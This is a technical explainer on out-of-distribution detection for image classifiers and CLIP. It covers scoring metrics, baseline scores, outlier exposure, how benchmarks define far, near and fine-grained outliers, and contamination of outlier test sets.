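# Far, near and fine-grained out-of-distribution detection, and what a language model's knowledge adds when no real outliers are available

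## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning system has to recognise. Inputs that belong to one of those classes are in-distribution (ID). For images, researchers sort OOD inputs by their distance from the known classes: far (a texture shown to a bird classifier), near (a zebra shown to a classifier whose classes include horses but not zebras) and fine-grained (a bird species missing from a bird classifier's classes).

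The task matters wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A diagnostic system that cannot flag an unfamiliar scan will name a disease from its list when it could have passed the scan to a doctor. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, among other fields, study closely related problems. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) finds that models combining vision and language have blurred the boundaries between these fields.

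### A classifier has to choose

An image classifier with K classes computes one number per class, the logit. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. There is no class for "none of these", so the classifier assigns a picture of something else to whichever class fits best, even if none fits well.

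A classifier often assigns an input from outside its training classes to one of those classes with high confidence. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a photograph of a house number to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes. The network gave its top class a probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

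The softmax formula is part of the cause. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, and the exponential turns a modest lead into near-certainty. Logits of 9, 3 and 3 give the top class a probability of 0.995, and so do logits of 1, −5 and −5, although the second set reflects much weaker evidence for every class.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability, though misleading if taken literally, still tends to be lower on OOD images than on ID ones. They built a detector on this difference, and it became the standard baseline for ordinary classifiers.

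### Score, threshold and two measures

A detector consists of a score S(x), which is higher for images that look in-distribution (ID), and a threshold λ. It accepts an image x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Researchers usually set λ so that 95% of ID images are accepted. Setting the threshold this way requires no outliers, although measuring how well the detector works does.

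Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 of every 100 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no OOD inputs. Researchers use two other measures instead.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and one that separates ID from OOD images perfectly gets 100%.

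Suppose five ID images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five OOD images score 0.85, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. Letting through at least 95% of five ID images means letting through all five, so the threshold is 0.40. Two of the five OOD images, at 0.85 and 0.50, also pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

For AUROC, compare every ID image with every OOD image and count how often the ID image wins:

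| ID score | OOD scores below it | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.85, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 |

That makes 21 wins in 25 comparisons, an AUROC of 84%.

If the lowest-scoring ID image scored 0.15 instead of 0.40, the threshold would drop with it, four of the five outliers would pass, and FPR95 would double to 80%. AUROC would fall only to 19/25, or 76%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, so two methods can differ widely in FPR95 even when their AUROCs are similar.

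AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The random noise in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment had a mean top probability of 91%, yet the detector reached an AUROC of 90% on it because real digits mostly scored higher.

Some papers treat the outlier as the positive class, so their "FPR95" is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the ten original scores, this changes FPR95 from 40% to 60% but leaves AUROC the same. Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are, because both treat the ID and OOD images as separate pools. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 40%, with ID as the positive class, and receives 1,000 inputs, ten of them OOD. It rejects about 50 ID images and six outliers, so roughly nine in ten alarms are false.

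### How CLIP compares an image with a name

The classifiers so far learned their classes from labelled images and would need retraining for a new list of classes. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) can use a new list without retraining. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text.

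CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. Any image in a batch could go with any text, which makes N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. For an image vector v and a text vector $t_i$ it is

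$$s_i(x) = \frac{v \cdot t_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_i \rVert}$$

and it equals 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes each class name into a short sentence such as "a photo of a horse", encodes the sentences once, and picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. A new task requires only a new list of names. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training images.

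The list is still closed, however. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree that CLIP labels a bird because the list offers nothing closer. The paper turns the same comparison into a detector by measuring how well the best name on the list fits the image. An ID image usually has one name that suits it, whereas an OOD image has none. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later stated that the highest similarity to an ID name tends to be larger for ID images on average, though this is not guaranteed for any single image.

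Ming and colleagues call such a detector zero-shot, meaning that it needs only the class names and no training on ID images. However, choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images still requires scoring a sample of them, though the sample needs no labels and doesn't change the model.

Ming and colleagues define ID and OOD by the task's list of names, not by what was in CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs. "Unknown" therefore means absent from the list. If the list has only horses, a zebra is OOD even though CLIP may well have learned what one looks like.

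Wording affects the result too. Ming and colleagues lowered a large CLIP model's average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, from 38.17% to 35.23% by averaging the vectors of five differently phrased sentences per class. Lee and colleagues report that detectors of this type tolerate ordinary image noise but are very sensitive to how the text is phrased.

### Three baselines

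Nearly all work in this field uses three scores as baselines. With CLIP, each score uses only the cosines $s_1, \dots, s_K$ between the image and the K ID names.

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the score Ming and colleagues proposed, measures how much better the best-fitting name matches the image than the other names do. The temperature τ, which sharpens or flattens the softmax, is 1 in most of their experiments.

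$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i s_i$$

MaxLogit measures how well the best-fitting name fits, regardless of the others.

$$S_{\text{Energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/T}$$

Energy measures the total evidence for all the names, again with a temperature T. Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so it is low for ID images. The formula above flips the sign so that ID images score high.

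Two invented images and a list of three names bring out the difference, with τ and T both at 1:

| | Cosines | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.26, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.347 | 0.26 | 1.319 |
| Image B | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.336 | 0.26 | 1.352 |

MCM ranks A as the more likely ID image, Energy ranks B higher, and MaxLogit cannot tell them apart. This is no accident of the numbers. When the cosines lie close together, as CLIP's do, a first-order expansion gives

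$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{K}, \qquad S_{\text{Energy}} \approx \log K + \bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over the list. MCM thus tracks the lead of the best name over the average, Energy tracks the average, and MaxLogit is the sum of the two.

MaxLogit and Energy come from work on ordinary classifiers, where the logits $z_i$ replace the cosines. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced MaxLogit because a classifier with hundreds of similar classes spreads its probability among them, so a normal ID image receives a low top probability. With a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, using the top logit instead of the top probability raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels. The house number with a softmax score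 of 0.99 had an Energy score of 7.11, against 11.19 for the genuine image. *TriScore* (2026) still uses this formula but first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes receive large logits on ID images regardless of the evidence.

With CLIP, the order often reverses, and softmax helps. Ming and colleagues attribute this to training. An ordinary classifier learns to push the correct logit far above the rest, so softmax exaggerates a gap that is already wide, whereas CLIP's cosines stay close together and softmax amplifies the highest one's small lead. With 100 ImageNet classes, the threshold on the highest cosine was about 0.26, while the second-highest cosine of an OOD image was about 0.23. Ming and colleagues also prove that softmax cannot raise the false positive rate if an OOD image's cosines are nearly uniform and the temperature τ exceeds a bound that depends on the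 dataset.

How much it helps depends on the list of classes. On ImageNet-1K, MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.74%, compared with 69.08% for the highest cosine alone. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog breeds, MCM had 1.70% and the highest cosine 0.14%. The highest cosine therefore did better on the pet breeds, although *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MCM as generally the better separator of the two. The expansion suggests a reason. A photograph of a street has a low average cosine because it resembles no breed, and MCM discards that average. With a thousand mixed classes, the average carries less information and the highest cosine's lead carries more. A claimed improvement on "the baseline" should therefore be checked against all three.

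### Outlier exposure

All three scores use what the model knows about the ID classes. Another approach is to show the detector examples of what it should reject. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took classifiers already trained on an ID dataset and trained them a little further, typically for ten passes over the data, on ID images mixed with images from a large unrelated collection. The objective has two terms:

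$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The right-hand term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/K, on an outlier, so training pushes the network's predictions on outliers towards uniform. The weight w was 0.5 for images. The detection score is still the top softmax probability.

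For the small-image datasets the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after the removal of every image that also appears in CIFAR. For the larger images they came from ImageNet-22K, with its roughly 22,000 classes, minus the 1,000 of ImageNet-1K. The outliers in the test came from other datasets, and AUROC rose for every ID dataset:

| ID dataset | Outliers in training | AUROC before | AUROC after |
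|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The paper's own FPR95 figures count false alarms on ID images, so they can't be compared with figures that use the definition above. Liu and colleagues reran the method in 2020 with ID as the positive class. Outlier exposure cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.04% to 8.53%, averaged over six sets of outliers. Replacing the softmax term with one that raises the energy of outliers and lowers that of ID images reduced it further, to 3.32%.

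Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich argue that training outliers need not resemble the ones a detector meets later. This matters because, as they acknowledge, it may be difficult to know in advance which outliers will arrive in real use. They have some evidence from the house-number classifier, which became better at rejecting emojis when its training outliers were all natural photographs.

The same paper also shows the limits of that reply. Noisy copies of ID images did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and learned nothing about other anomalies. Images from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real images raised it to 97.2%. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, while 50,000 varied images worked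 nearly as well as the whole web collection. In the text experiments, training on outliers closer to the ID data produced noticeably better detectors, because a network can reject very distant outliers using a trivial cue.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) later supported this with a proof that, under Liu and colleagues' energy-based training, the best possible detector is equivalent to a two-way classifier between the ID images and the particular outliers in the training set. What the detector learns to reject therefore depends on the choice of outliers. The objection still holds in a narrower form. Outlier exposure can generalise, but it needs a large and varied collection of real images, with every ID class removed and preferably close to those classes, and a round of training for each new task.

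CLIP compares images with text, so class names that are not on the ID list can be used in place of outlier images. Such a name can give an outlier something else to match, and adding it requires neither photographs nor training. According to Ming and colleagues, Fort and colleagues tried this in 2021 by giving CLIP a set of candidate OOD names and summing the probability assigned to them. Ming and colleagues objected that such a set is typically not available, which is also the objection to relying on outlier images.

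Knowing the names of the OOD classes could improve detection a lot. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP the true OOD names in a test with ImageNet-1K as ID and photographs of places as outliers. FPR95 was 13.24%, compared with 44.71% for MCM. No deployed system would have those names, so their method, EOE, has a language model guess some to use in place of images of real outliers. How to choose such names was still an open research problem in 2026, when *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) treated them as an approximation to the true OOD labels.

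## What separates far, near and fine-grained outliers?

Cao and colleagues call an outlier fine-grained if it belongs to the same broad category as the ID classes, and otherwise near or far depending on how closely its class resembles any of them. They set no cut-off between near and far, so in practice the meaning of each term depends on the datasets they pair up:

| Regime | ID classes | Outliers |
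|---|---|---|
| Far | Bird species (CUB-200-2011), car models (Stanford Cars), dishes (Food-101), cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist (wild species), SUN and Places (scenes), Textures |
| Near | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20, then the same test with the roles swapped |
| Fine-grained | Half the classes of one dataset: 100 birds, 98 cars, 50 dishes or 18 pet breeds | The other half: 100 birds, 98 cars, 51 dishes or 19 pet breeds |

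Ming and colleagues had already built the two datasets in the near test from ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet-10 mirrors the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 holds twenty classes similar in meaning to those in ImageNet-10. How similar they are varies a good deal. For example, the steam locomotives in ImageNet-20 are further from their closest matches in ImageNet-10, vehicles such as trucks and ships, than a zebra is from a horse.

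Distances vary in the fine-grained test too, because Cao and colleagues chose the halves at random. They mention the frigatebird and the ovenbird as examples of similar subclasses, but a frigatebird is a large black seabird and an ovenbird is a small songbird of the forest floor. Some unlisted species closely resemble one on the ID list, while others resemble none of them.

Fine-grained detection overlaps only partly with open-set recognition, the older task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, though Cao and colleagues treat the two as the same. A common open-set test splits CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, into six known classes and four unknown ones. In one possible split, a classifier of animals has to reject trucks. The images all come from one dataset, but a truck and a frog share no useful category.

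### The same words under other rules

Other researchers define "near" and "far" differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with shared code for comparing detectors, divides outliers by two kinds of shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows. Covariate shift is a change in how it looks, such as its style, source or quality, while the class stays the same. Near outliers differ from the ID images only by semantic shift, and far outliers also have an obvious covariate shift.

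This rule has odd results when two datasets look alike but have unrelated subjects. Yang and colleagues count small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) as near outliers for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), because the two datasets have a similar background style. They count ordinary photographs as far outliers.

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, separate near from far outliers by meaning alone. They count a class as near if it shares a superclass (a broader class) with at least one ID class. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. From each superclass, the researchers picked two classes at random as ID and used the other three as near outliers, which gave 40 ID classes and 60 near ones. Their far outliers come from unrelated sources, such as images of textures and house numbers.

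A third rule classifies outliers by the dataset they come from. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for recognising human actions in video, calls an outlier near if it comes from held-out classes of the ID dataset and far if it comes from another dataset. One of its near tests splits the 101 actions in UCF101 into 50 known and 51 unknown. Cao and colleagues also hold out classes from the ID dataset, but call the resulting tests fine-grained.

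The table below sorts five pairs under all four rules. If a benchmark contains the pair, the label follows that benchmark's grouping. Otherwise, the label comes from applying the stated rule.

| Outlier and ID classes | Cao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, against ImageNet-1K | far | far | far | far |
| iNaturalist species, against ImageNet-1K | far | near | depends on the species | far |
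| T-shirt, against handwritten digits | far | near | far | far |
| Zebra, against a list with horses, both from ImageNet | near | near | near | near |
| Unlisted bird species, against other birds in the same dataset | fine-grained | near | near | near |

The four rules agree only on the texture and the zebra. Even a single benchmark can classify the same dataset differently from one version to the next. In 2022, OpenOOD's far outliers for ImageNet-1K were textures, handwritten digits and house numbers, while iNaturalist counted as near. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the far sets in version 1.5, and SSB-hard and NINCO as the near sets. Near-OOD averages from the two versions are therefore based on different images, so comparing them is a poor way to measure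 progress.

The outliers in the two newer near sets are closer in meaning to the ID classes. SSB-hard, part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues (2022), draws on the larger ImageNet collection for classes that lie close to the usual 1,000 in a hierarchy of concepts. NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) is a smaller set whose makers checked every image by hand.

Version 1.5 also adds images that a detector should accept despite a covariate shift: corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), ImageNet classes in other styles (ImageNet-R) and newly collected images of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-V2). Lu and colleagues give the example of a cartoon dog, which is still a dog. This setting, called full-spectrum, tests whether a detector responds to an image's class or only to its style. A test on far outliers alone can miss this difference.

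A user of EOE also has to pick one of three prompts, one for each regime, before seeing any outlier. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but report that EOE still beats MCM in most cases when it uses the far prompt throughout.

### Ways to measure the distance

A numerical measure might seem to settle such disagreements. Researchers have several, and they measure different things.

One way to separate near outliers from far ones is by their position in WordNet, a database of English words that links concepts to broader and narrower ones. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so any two ImageNet classes have a position relative to each other. Kim and colleagues use the simplest test, which counts two classes as near if they share a parent. A can opener is near a plunger because WordNet lists both under "hand tool". A lawn mower is the only ImageNet class under "garden tool",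 so it has no near outliers.

Whether an outlier counts as near under the shared-superclass rule depends heavily on how the makers of the hierarchy grouped the classes. CIFAR-100 has two superclasses for vehicles. One contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, and the other contains lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. If buses were the only vehicles among the ID classes, a bicycle would count as near, but a streetcar would not, even though it looks much more like a bus.

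**Path length.** A graded version counts the steps between two concepts. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged three such measures from WordNet. The first is the inverse of the shortest path between the concepts. The second, Wu-Palmer, also considers the depth of their closest common ancestor in the hierarchy, so sharing the ancestor "equine" counts for more than sharing "object". The third, Leacock-Chodorow, rescales the path length with a logarithm.

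They used the average to decide which ImageNet classes a classifier of scenes, trained on Places365, should treat as familiar. The answer varied widely with the method:

| Method | ImageNet classes counted as ID, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Same class name in both datasets | 32 |
| WordNet similarity, at three thresholds | 56, 90 or 140 |
| Labelling by hand | 356 |

Much of the gap between WordNet and the human labels comes from how they treat objects and the places where people find them. A photograph labelled "bed" in ImageNet may show a bedroom, and "bedroom" is a Places365 class, so a scene classifier that predicts "bedroom" is correct. But bed and bedroom are far apart in WordNet because one is furniture and the other is a room. Recalcati and colleagues counted such objects as ID in their hand labelling.

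**Similarity of text embeddings.** CLIP compares an image with a class name by cosine similarity, which can also compare two names. With ImageNet-20 as the ID dataset, Cao and colleagues dropped any suggested outlier label whose cosine similarity to an ID name exceeded 0.85, because labels that close would cause the detector to reject ID images. The measure needs no hierarchy and can capture associations such as the one between bed and bedroom. But a name alone can be ambiguous, as "crane" is, and two things with unrelated names can look the same.

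Comparing image vectors measures similarity without using class names. But these vectors capture both subject and style, so two images may be far apart because they show different kinds of objects or only because they are different kinds of photographs.

**Confusion.** Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed measuring how often a well-informed classifier would mistake the outliers for ID images. They train a group of classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together, with labels for both. For each OOD test image x they add up the probability that the classifiers, on average, assign to the ID classes. The confusion log probability is the logarithm of the mean over the OOD test set D:

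$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{k\in \text{ID}} p_k(x)\right)$$

The CLP is −2.3 if the classifiers give the ID classes 10% of the probability on average, and −6.9 if they give them 0.1%. Values closer to zero mean nearer outliers. Unlike word hierarchies, the CLP reflects what images look like, but calculating it requires labelled outliers. It is therefore useful for building a benchmark, but the user of a deployed detector cannot use it to find out which regime to expect.

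The same pair can be close by a visual measure and far apart by a semantic one. Recalcati and colleagues' scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, which they attributed to the round shapes. WordNet groups words by meaning, which gives no reason to place a lighthouse near a bank vault.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, measured how well a linear classifier can separate ID from OOD images using the features of a network trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained the classifier on half of each OOD set and an equal number of ID images. Its AUROC was 96.8% on SSB-hard and 93.6% on NINCO, so SSB-hard looks easier. But SSB-hard was harder for actual detectors, which see no outliers in advance. The best of ten reached 77.2% on SSB-hard and 85.2% on NINCO.

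Long and colleagues conclude that the network's features separate SSB-hard from ImageNet and that current detectors fail to use the difference. That is plausible, but the probe can also pick up non-semantic differences. It reached 98.7% on ImageNet-C, which consists of corrupted pictures of the ID classes, so some of its success on SSB-hard could come from differences in how the photographs look.

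### One photograph, several regimes

Each of these measures describes a relation between an image and a list of classes. A photograph of a leopard is a far outlier for a classifier of car models and a near outlier for one that separates lions from tigers. It is a fine-grained outlier if the list holds every big cat except the leopard, and it is not an outlier if the list includes "mammal".

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect at the scale of whole datasets. This benchmark covers object detection, where a model has to locate each object in an image as well as name it. It compares outlier images from two large collections, COCO and Open Images, with two ID datasets. Montoya and colleagues sorted the outliers for Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday categories, into near and far by hand. Laptops are near because VOC includes televisions, and zebras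 because it includes horses. The outliers for BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes, came from the same two collections but were less similar to the ID data, as measured by the cosines between CLIP image vectors. Montoya and colleagues call these outliers "farther".

They also found a trade-off that image classification does not have. Models located near-OOD objects more easily than far-OOD ones but confused them with ID classes more often. The models more often missed far-OOD and farther-OOD objects entirely, which may be just as dangerous on a road.

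For a classifier trained from scratch, the ID list also determines which features the network learns. Long and colleagues tested this with the dog breeds in ImageNet. They trained one set of networks on 100 breeds as separate classes. For another set, they merged those breeds into one "dog" class and added 99 non-dog classes. They then tested how well 15 detection methods could distinguish the 100 familiar breeds from 26 new ones. The methods had AUROCs of 50% to 53%, little better than chance, on the networks trained with the merged class, and 59% to 77% on those trained with separate breeds.

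A classifier with the class "dog" should accept a new breed, because a new breed is still a dog, so the poor result with merged breeds is not really a failure. Long and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, arguing that an unseen breed is a fair outlier for ImageNet-1K, which lists many breeds, but not for CIFAR-10, which has a single class for all dogs.

### Whether far sets belong in a benchmark

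Long and colleagues turn this idea into a general account of which outliers a classifier can detect. In the simplest version, the inputs of each ID class form a cloud around a centre $\mu_i$, and all the clouds have the same round shape. The differences between the centres span what they call the semantic difference space:

$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\; \dots,\; \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

Every direction perpendicular to S belongs to the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about training, that a linear classifier's outputs end up not depending on the covariate space. If an outlier class differs from an ID class only in those directions, the classifier produces the same outputs for both, and no score computed from the outputs can separate them.

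Results on an artificial dataset with two semantic and two covariate dimensions support this. The AUROC was about 50% for outliers that differed from an ID class only in the covariate dimensions, and 73% to 80% for outliers with a semantic difference.

The proof does not fully extend to real networks. Long and colleagues extend it to non-linear models only by assuming, among other things, that the inputs are independent of one another, and they present the extension as conceptual. Their experiments also show networks responding to differences that the theory predicts they will ignore. They trained networks to recognise objects in several styles of image and tested them on the same objects in an unfamiliar style. The top softmax probability separated quick sketches from the familiar styles with an AUROC of 80%, but clip art with only 53%. Long and colleagues attribute similar results on ImageNet-C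 and ImageNet-R to unintended factors that entered the semantic difference space during training. This explanation makes the theory harder to test, because any difference a network detects can be said to lie in that space.

The theory does help explain why far outliers are usually easy to detect. A network trained only on dog breeds separated dogs from other kinds of object with an AUROC of 93% to 98%, depending on the method. Images with no breed features could be distinguished even though the network had never been trained on anything but dogs. Success on such images is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle a new breed.

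Another criticism of far sets is that they leave little room for improvement. The best method in Long and colleagues' comparison reached 97.9% on iNaturalist and 97.5% on Textures. Yang and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that raising a score from 99.2% to 99.4% was no longer valuable. Long and colleagues still consider these sets useful as sanity checks, but too easy for ranking strong methods.

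How easy a far set is depends on the detector, though. Those near-perfect results come from a network trained on ImageNet-1K. MCM, which uses CLIP with only the 1,000 class names, accepts 57.85% of the texture images as in-distribution at the usual threshold. Testing such detectors without far sets would hide a large weakness.

Far sets can also be easy for reasons unrelated to their content. Many papers used a version of the scene dataset LSUN in which poor resizing had left visible artefacts. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the set with proper resizing. One well-known detector, based on the distance between an image's features and each class average, had a published AUROC of 98.2% with CIFAR-100 as ID and the old LSUN images as outliers. On the rebuilt images it scored 51.76%. Kim and colleagues also used only 40 of the 100 ID classes, but a fall nearly to chance level suggests that the detector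 had mostly been picking up the artefacts.

### What changes when classes are sorted by meaning

Recalcati and colleagues tested whether choosing outliers more carefully would change which detector performs best. They compared six detection methods on seven test sets, using a network trained on the Places365 scene dataset. The easiest test set used house numbers as outliers. In another, every ImageNet class counted as OOD unless its name also appeared in Places365. For three others, they used WordNet to decide which ImageNet classes were ID. For the remaining two, they used human labels and added images from a second scene dataset.

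OODL, which passes features from inside the network to a separate classifier, had the highest AUROC on house numbers (99.81%) but the lowest on both sets with human labels (67.49% and 68.43%). MaxLogit tied for first on those two sets, with 75.87% and 76.38%.

This supports their claim that the benchmark affects the ranking, although the whole change comes from OODL. The other five methods keep the same order by AUROC on all seven sets, apart from ties. OODL keeps its lead on the three WordNet sets and loses it only with the human labels. The study covers one ID dataset and one network, which is too few to tell how often such reversals happen.

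MaxLogit scored higher with human labels than on the simple ImageNet test, where its AUROC was 69.79%. One likely reason is that confidently classifying a bed as a bedroom is no longer an error under the human labels. Recalcati and colleagues add that some of their labels may match the network's biases, so that its mistakes are scored as correct. For instance, the network tends to classify pets as "veterinarian office", perhaps because pets are common in the training photographs of that class.

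### Outliers that show ID classes

The bedroom problem also arises in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues' far test uses ImageNet-1K as ID and Places as the outliers, so a scene counts as OOD even if an object from an ImageNet class is in the middle of it. A detector that accepts the image is counted as wrong, even though it has found something it was supposed to recognise.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the standard outlier sets for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* and found serious faults in most of them. In some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from an ID class. In response, they built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

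The effect on the scores is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the OOD set really shows ID classes, and the detector treats those images like any other ID image. It then accepts 95% of them. If its FPR95 on the genuine outliers is f, the measured value is

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = 0.95\,c + (1-c)\,f$$

If half the images in an OOD test set contained ID objects, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 47.5% and an AUROC of 75%. Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors, because one that wrongly rejects ID objects in cluttered scenes scores better than one that recognises them.

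The problem extends beyond ImageNet-1K. When Yang and colleagues prepared Tiny ImageNet, a set of 10,000 small test images, as outliers for CIFAR-10, they removed 1,207 images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. For CIFAR-100 they removed 2,502, a quarter of the set. If those 2,502 images had stayed in, even a perfect detector would have had an FPR95 of about 24%. They also removed 1,305 of the 36,500 test images in Places365.

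Removing whole classes is quicker than checking images, but it can discard most of a dataset's classes. Kim and colleagues dropped a class from their far sets if any keyword in its name matched an ImageNet class in WordNet, or was a parent, child or sibling of one. This left 32 of the 101 classes in Food-101, 45 of the 256 in the object dataset Caltech-256 and 82 of the 365 in Places365. For video, Dong and colleagues removed 31 of the 101 actions in UCF101 before using the rest as outliers to another dataset.

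Even a strict filter on class names misses objects that nobody labelled. Montoya and colleagues found people in the outlier images of the standard object-detection benchmark, although "person" was an ID class. Some images showed dining tables, also an ID class, with labels only for the spoons, knives, glasses and food on them. The researchers removed the labelled overlaps automatically, then inspected the remaining images one by one.

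## Why is each regime hard?

Outliers should be easier to reject the further they are from the ID classes, and MCM's average results fit this pattern. Cao and colleagues ran MCM with the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16, in all three regimes. Its average FPR95 was 2.68% on far outliers for four small ID datasets (birds, cars, dishes and pets), 11.20% on near outliers and 68.72% on fine-grained ones. A detector that scores images at random has an FPR95 of 95%, because it accepts outliers as often as ID images.

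Distance explains only part of the difference, though. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, MCM accepted 42.77% of far outliers, almost four times its average on near outliers for the much shorter lists of ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. The table gives FPR95 for all three baselines in Cao and colleagues' tests:

| Regime | ID classes | Outliers | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Birds, cars, dishes, pets (average) | Four sets | 2.68% | 0.69% | 1.01% |
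| Far | CIFAR-10 | Four sets | 15.50% | 17.77% | 28.29% |
| Far | CIFAR-100 | The same four as for CIFAR-10 | 75.11% | 67.48% | 72.90% |
| Far | ImageNet-1K | Four sets | 42.77% | 69.08% | 82.21% |
| Near | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00% | 9.70% | 10.30% |
| Near | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40% | 14.00% | 16.40% |
| Near | ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 79.40% | 80.35% | 86.10% |
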